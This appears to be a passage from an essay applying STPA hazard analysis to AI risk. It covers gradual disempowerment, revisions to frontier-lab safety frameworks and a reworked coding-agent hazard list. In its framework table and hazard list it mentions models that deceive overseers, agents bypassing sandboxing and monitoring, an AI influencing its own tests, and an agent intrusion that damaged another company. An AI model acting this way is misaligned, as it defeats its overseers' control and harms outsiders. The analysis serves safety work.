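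Even with a fixed cut-off, slower losses are harder to date precisely. If the error in the share is 2 percentage points either way, the date it crosses the cut-off is uncertain by 2 years either way when the share falls by one point a year, and by 8 years when it falls by a quarter of a point a year.

A bigger problem is that the measures may not track the real loss. If the critic is right that income from capital would still go to people, labour's share of income could fall to zero while many people kept their influence. Other measures may move in the wrong direction for years. In a model of automation that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. A regulator watching wages would have little warning of the collapse.

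### Whether people could still take a decision back

An analyst could instead ask whether people are still able to reverse a delegation to AI. The loss would then read:

*The people responsible for a decision order that humans make it again, and T months later humans are still unable to do so to the earlier standard.*

Suppose an AI system decides 8,000 benefit claims a day for a government agency. A caseworker can decide 20 a day, so the agency would need 400 of them to do without the AI. It had 400 when it installed the system, and it has lost 5 a month since then through retirement. It can recruit and train 50 new caseworkers a month. If T is 3 months, the agency can replace 150 people in time, so it needs to keep at least 250:

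400 − (3 × 50) = 250

(400 − 250) ÷ 5 = 30 months

The agency can no longer take the decision back after 30 months. Nobody would notice the change that day, because the AI would still be deciding every claim on time, but auditors with the staffing records could work out the date in advance. The test also separates harmless from dangerous reliance better than a trend in the AI's share of decisions does, because the AI makes all the decisions in both month 1 and month 31.

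Keeping 250 trained caseworkers at $60,000 each would cost $15 million a year for a backup that the agency hopes never to need. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep people in charge to lose ground to rivals that don't, and they point out that more expensive safeguards create a stronger incentive to get around them. The Polish doctors' results suggest that the caseworkers would also need practice, so the agency would have to give them real claims to decide.

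Testing one decision at a time misses the connections between systems, which are central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Ten agencies might each pass the test by planning to recruit the same 150 former caseworkers. Any one of them could take its decisions back, but they could not all do so at once. A government could test several agencies together, but this would cost more and cause the public more disruption.

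Nobody minds that some delegations are irreversible. For example, no telephone company could bring back manual switchboards within three months. Stakeholders would therefore have to list the decisions they want to be able to take back, such as sentencing criminals, setting taxes and going to war. The test is also hard to apply to beliefs, because nobody can order a person to form an opinion again without the influence of AI. The nearest equivalent is to remove the AI and test what people can do, as Bastani and colleagues did with the students.

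### Indicators without a top event

The third repair is to stop trying to date the loss and instead watch for signs that it is becoming more likely. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues want early warnings of harmful feedback between systems, for example when AI companies' profits begin to shape the rules on AI.

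This suits the evidence better than a single threshold, and regulators could start before anyone agreed on what disempowerment means. But without a top event, analysts cannot calculate a probability, set an acceptable limit, or work out which combinations of conditions would be enough to cause the loss. They also cannot test whether an indicator gives early warning, because they have not defined the loss it should predict.

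False alarms would be frequent. Suppose regulators watch 20 indicators, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any year. If the indicators were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

If regulators acted only when three indicators triggered an alarm in the same year, that chance would fall to about 8 percent. But the indicators are not independent. A recession could lower wages, increase lobbying and push companies to automate all at once, so three alarms might have one ordinary cause.

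Regulators would also have to decide in advance how to respond to alarms. "If three indicators raise an alarm, agencies must pause new delegations to AI" is a usable rule, but it brings back a threshold, and regulators would still have to justify the number. This threshold triggers a precaution that officials can lift if they were wrong, and it does not have to mark the moment of catastrophe. In STPA, a measurable condition such as the agency's missing caseworkers could be a hazard leading to an undated loss, "people no longer influence how they are governed".

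### When the people affected do not report a loss

All three repairs need someone to choose the measures, decisions or indicators that matter, and in STPA stakeholders make that choice. Gradual disempowerment could change the stakeholders too. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it may cause kinds of harm that people cannot easily recognise in advance. The critic, in constructing the most convincing version of the scenario, imagines elites whose ideologies "increasingly deny this is really a loss at all".

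Small signs of this problem have already appeared. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with disempowering potential more highly than others. Users gave lower ratings than usual when they seemed to have acted on the chatbot's judgement and regretted it, but those who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still gave high ones. The Turkish students who did worse on the exam did not think they had learned less. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor way to look for erosion, just as complaints are a poor way to detect manipulation.

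Testing people's abilities avoids relying on what they report. It works for mathematics and colonoscopies, where someone knows the right answer, but much less well for political judgement or taste. For those, researchers could compare people who use AI heavily with similar people who don't. If Jedlička is right that countries will adopt AI at different speeds, the slower countries would provide a comparison for a while. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to adopt AI to reach every country. If they are right, the comparison would disappear when it was most useful.

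Another safeguard is to record which decisions people today would not want to lose. Analysts could then measure later changes against judgements people made before AI had much influence on them. However, this gives today's stakeholders a say over later people, who may have good reasons to want something else. An aristocrat in 1750 would have listed his family's seat in Parliament, and his great-grandchildren might have been right to remove it. An analyst comparing the two lists could see that the family had changed its mind, but would need other evidence to tell whether it had learned something or lost the ability to object.

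## How the list of AI losses changes as new kinds of harm appear

AI companies and regulators have revised their lists of dangers several times since 2023. Most revisions responded to new AI capabilities. Only a few changed what counts as a loss, and those matter most for a top-down analysis.

### New routes and new losses

Suppose a model learns to design a virus that no existing vaccine stops. People could now die in a new way, but analysts only need to add hazards, because "loss of life" is already in the loss set, the full list of losses that the analysis sets out to prevent. Now suppose a model learns to make a convincing naked picture of anyone from a photograph of their face. If the loss set contains only deaths, injuries and property damage, analysts would have to change it, because no entry covers what the person in the picture has suffered.

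Analysts can ask whether the new harm could happen while every loss on the list was avoided. If it couldn't, it is a new route to an old loss. If it could, and stakeholders would object to it, a loss is missing from the list. The answer depends on the starting list, because analysts who had already listed loss of privacy would treat the naked picture as a new route to that loss.

By this test, the categories in company safety frameworks are mostly routes to losses. Touzet and colleagues similarly write that model capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves". OpenAI's 2025 framework lists its categories on the first page and defines the loss, "severe harm", in a footnote.

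### What changed between 2023 and December 2026

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside testers examined four frontier risks, which OpenAI listed for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber risk, risks from the model's use of tools, and self-replication. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published on 18 December, dropped tool use from the list, added persuasion, and made self-replication part of a broader category called model autonomy. OpenAI also promised to keep looking for unidentified categories of catastrophic risk.

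Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, focused on weapons and on models that could act and copy themselves on their own. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Both companies have changed their lists since.

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
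| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its self-replication threshold into a checkpoint for further testing, and adds a threshold for models that can do AI research | Such models could speed up AI development unpredictably | Routes |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind adds models that deceive their overseers | A model might deliberately undermine human control | Routes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gives AI self-improvement its own category | Rapid, hard-to-track progress could have severe consequences, and needs its own tests | Routes |
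| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion | It did not fit the criteria for severe harm | Routes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI raises the human toll in its definition from "many individuals" to "thousands" | The gravest risks should get attention in proportion to their size | Losses (narrower) |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Models might change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Unclear, because "severe" harm could be of any kind |
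| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation of democratic processes, and incidents with more than 50 deaths | Californian and European rules | Losses (wider) |

Four of the seven changes concern only the routes to losses. OpenAI made both of the clear changes to the losses themselves, and it made the one that widened them because it wrote its second framework to satisfy the law. Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports, but that changed what the company promises to do about the risks, not the list of losses.

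OpenAI's rules make it much easier to add a new route to a listed loss than to add a new loss. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that it could lead to severe harm as the footnote defines it. A capability that threatened something else, such as privacy or self-government, would fail that test, however serious the threat. None of the five criteria involves checking whether the footnote's definition is still right. OpenAI's December 2023 promise to look for unknown categories of risk had the same limit, because OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk by deaths, severe harm to people and economic damage.

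The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face caused a loss that was not on OpenAI's list, because the damage fell on another company and was far too small to count as severe harm. Yet OpenAI had described the route the agents took fairly well. Fifteen months earlier, it had warned in the same framework that models able to automate cyberattacks and act alone for long periods might bypass its sandboxing and monitoring.

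OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards: the intrusion, and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds imagined in a document that mostly dates from 2023. Neither reason requires adding a loss to the list, because reaching an existing threshold means that a known route to a loss has become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, makes changes to safeguards, such as training frontier models without live internet access and no longer relying on sandboxing alone.

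The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice is more open to new losses. Developers must look for other risks besides the four they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The example *Safety and Security Framework* on METR's website shows how a developer might do this, by searching for any additional risk of large-scale harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society at large". This search could add a harm that nobody had named. However, developers do the search themselves, and each risk they add gives them more work.

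A recent EU change could also count as either a new loss or a new route to an existing one, depending on the list. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Lawmakers wrote the AI Act to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so under that law such images are a new route to harms it was already meant to prevent. The three American state laws count deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so even a million such images might not add to their totals.

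### Why a late addition is costly

In STPA, stakeholders have to identify the losses before any analysis begins. Leveson and Thomas write that hazards, however, "need not be set in stone" because later steps may uncover new ones. Analysts studying a command or a missing signal can notice that it leads to a loss by a route they had not listed, and add a hazard. But they judge everything they find by the losses they already have, so no later step gives them a similar reason to add a loss. A missing loss usually stays missing until something outside the analysis, such as an accident or a complaint, reveals it.

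A claim to have found every hazard therefore holds only for the losses on the list. Suppose analysts list deaths and injuries at a chemical plant, find 10 hazards, and prove that there are no others. If the town then asks them to protect its river as well, the proof won't cover slow leaks that kill fish without harming people. The 10 hazards remain valid, but the analysts have to search the whole plant again for hazards to the river.

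### A seventh loss for the coding-agent study

Carlucci and colleagues deliberately drew the boundary of their coding-agent study at the company and left harm to outsiders off its six losses. They also call their results exploratory rather than exhaustive, so the following exercise does not refute anything they claim. It asks what would have happened if a regulator had read their list after the Hugging Face intrusion and insisted on one more entry:

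*L-7: damage to the systems, data or services of organisations outside the company.*

The first job is to check the eight existing hazards against it.

| Hazard | How it could lead to L-7 |
|---|---|
| H-1: More permissions than the task requires | The agent finds a password for a supplier's website and can use it there |
| H-2: Output goes into use without independent checks | Faulty code reaches a product and exposes a customer's data |
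| H-3: Only automated filters see the raw monitoring data | A filter discards the alert about an attack on another company |
| H-4: Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities | A skilled hacker of a model runs behind barriers built for a weaker one |
| H-5: A task beyond the validated range | An agent validated only for writing code has to test a website's security, and attacks the live site |
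| H-6: The AI works faster than its overseers | The attack is over before anyone opens the log |
| H-7: The AI influences its own tests | A dangerous model passes and goes to work with access to customers' systems |
| H-8: Dependence on the AI prevents shutdown | The company cannot stop an agent that is already doing damage |

All eight hazards lead to L-7, at least by the loose standard that connected nearly every hazard to nearly every loss in the original study. The column for L-7 would therefore match the column for reputation, which also has eight ticks. L-7 could still add something to the analysis, because matching columns show only that the old hazards are relevant to the new loss, not that they are enough to account for it.

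To check that, the analysts can look for a situation in which none of the eight hazards is present but an outsider is still harmed. Suppose the company asks an agent to collect public documents from the web. The task requires internet access, so the agent has no excess permissions, and the company has validated it for this work. Its safeguards match its abilities, engineers have reviewed its code, people watch the raw logs live, the agent has had no influence over its own tests, and anyone on the team can switch it off. The agent requests pages from a small volunteer-run archive so quickly that the archive goes offline for a week. The staff think the download is going to plan, because nobody has asked them to check its effect on the archive.

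L-7 has occurred without any of the eight hazards, so the list needs a ninth:

*H-9: An AI agent is using another organisation's systems in a way that the organisation has not agreed to [L-3, L-5, L-7].*

The phrase "agreed to" needs revision, since the operator of a public website does not sign an agreement with each visitor. The analysts could refer instead to published limits on automated requests, as the aircraft hazard refers to minimum separation standards. But H-9 is a state of the company's own system that engineers can prevent, so adding it does not require moving the boundary.

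The brackets after H-9 include reputation (L-3) and legal standing (L-5) because in the worst case the archive finds out who was responsible. A careful analyst could therefore have reached H-9 from the original six losses, but the reason for preventing it would have been different. If the company cares about the archive only because of its reputation, it could meet the requirement by sending its requests through untraceable addresses. If the list had included neither reputation nor legal standing, H-9 would have led to no listed loss, and the analysts would have had no reason to look for it.

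Carlucci and colleagues wrote three constraints for each hazard: one to prevent it, one to detect and end it, and one to recover after a loss. For H-9 these might be:

- Agents must not use another organisation's systems in ways that it has not agreed to.
- If an agent does so, the company must detect it and cut off the agent's access.
- If damage has occurred, the company must tell the organisation, give it the relevant records and help it recover.

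The third constraint has no equivalent among the 24 in the original study. Several of those require the company to repair harm, but none requires it to tell an outside organisation what has happened, as Hugging Face needed OpenAI to do in July.

The rest of the analysis would also need revising. The study's control diagram has three controllers (the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent), which ultimately control the company's codebase. The diagram doesn't include outside systems, so the analysts would have to add them, along with any feedback from outside, such as a complaint from the archive. Then, for each of the diagram's 10 commands, they would have to ask whether giving it, not giving it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon could lead to H-9. That makes 40 more questions for a single new hazard.

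Revising the list of losses might take a few days on paper, but applying the change takes far more work once the system exists. After the intrusion, OpenAI "significantly restructured" its internal research systems to cut them off from the internet. Writing "no live internet access" into the requirements before anyone built those systems would have been much easier.

### Could a few general losses cover everything?

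An analyst could avoid late additions to the list by starting with losses general enough to cover every possible harm. They might list death, injury, property damage and violation of rights, and treat every new AI danger as another way to cause one of the four.

Most of the new kinds of AI harm since 2023 fit losses already on the list. New biological weapons kill people, AI self-improvement is dangerous because of what the improved systems might do, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face took data and damaged systems that belonged to others. The first example in Leveson and Thomas's list, "loss of life or injury to people", has not needed changing for AI.

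Most of the harder cases fall under the fourth loss, violation of rights. The person in the fake naked picture has suffered no physical injury or loss of property, but she has a right to privacy and dignity. This category seems to solve the problem because "rights" can include almost anything. But an analyst who lists only "violation of rights" has not yet considered any particular right, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has about 50 articles setting them out.

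The EU's experience suggests that this matters in practice. The AI Act protected fundamental rights from the start, and the 2024 text already required people to label deepfakes, but lawmakers still had to add the ban on intimate imagery two years later. The general loss, a violation of fundamental rights, covered this harm in principle but had not led them to ban it. "Loss of life" is a better guide for analysts because everyone knows what a death is and can imagine how one might happen.

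Some harms also fit the four losses badly. In the example of a benefits agency that can no longer function without its AI, nobody has died, lost property or suffered an obvious violation of rights, and every claimant still gets a decision on time. The same problem arises in a country whose citizens gradually lose influence over a government that treats them well. An analyst could stretch "rights" to include a right to self-government in practice, but anyone who did not already consider the citizens' declining influence a loss would reject that. The category of "people" may need revising too. If some AI systems turned out to be capable of suffering, "injury to people" would exclude them, and someone would have to decide whether to count harm to them as a loss.

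General losses are therefore a good first level, and analysts can put specific ones beneath them. Under "violation of rights", a company that makes image generators might list "a sexual image of a real person exists without that person's consent". This loss does well on the verdict test, and analysts can often date it. If a new harm fits under an existing heading, the analysts add an entry there and search for its hazards, but stakeholders do not have to decide again what they value.

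### Rules for revising a list

Organisations already have some rules for changing their categories. OpenAI reviews its tracked capabilities "periodically or when we learn significant new information", and a panel of senior staff advises on changes. Touzet and colleagues want risk models to change in response to new evaluations, incidents and results from red-teaming, in which people test a system by deliberately attacking it. Most of this evidence concerns the routes to losses. Rules for revising the losses themselves would need to cover five more things.

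Any incident that harms someone without causing a listed loss should prompt a review of the list, however small the harm. The Hugging Face intrusion would have been such an incident under OpenAI's definition. Complaints from outside the organisation are also a useful trigger, because outsiders notice harms that staff have no reason to record. A fixed yearly review would catch losses that build up gradually rather than in one incident, though in many years it would find nothing to add.

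If every complaint became a loss, the list would soon be too long to use. The archive example suggests a test. Before adding a loss, the analysts spend a day looking for a situation in which the loss occurs and no existing hazard is present. If they find one, they add the loss, because it leads to at least one requirement that nobody would otherwise have written. If they can't, they can record the proposal and come back to it. The test depends on the analysts' imagination, so failing to find such a situation is weak evidence that the loss is unnecessary.

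The losses in the coding-agent study are those of the developer and its executives. People outside the company would have listed L-7 first. A rule could let affected outsiders propose a loss and require a written answer. A veto would be harder to justify, because legitimate activity can also cause losses, as when a newspaper's investigation exposes a politician.

Companies could put losses that nobody can yet define well on a provisional list, as they already do with poorly understood capabilities. Examples are OpenAI's Research Categories and Google DeepMind's "exploratory" level for manipulation. A provisional loss, such as "people no longer influence how they are governed", would give analysts a reason to search for hazards but would not appear in any calculation of risk until it passed the verdict and date tests. Each entry would need an owner and a date for the next decision, because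 provisional entries could easily be forgotten.

Readers need a full record of changes to the list of losses to interpret older results. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* did explain where the company would handle it instead. But in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns readers not to rely on the new framework's official change log because it is incomplete. OpenAI also raised its bar for which harms count in April 2025, so a finding of no severe harm in 2026 is easier to reach than a finding of no catastrophic risk was in 2024, though the two look the same in a headline. Organisations could put the version of the list on every claim ("no known hazards remain for the losses of April 2025") and assess new models against both the old and new lists for a year after any change.
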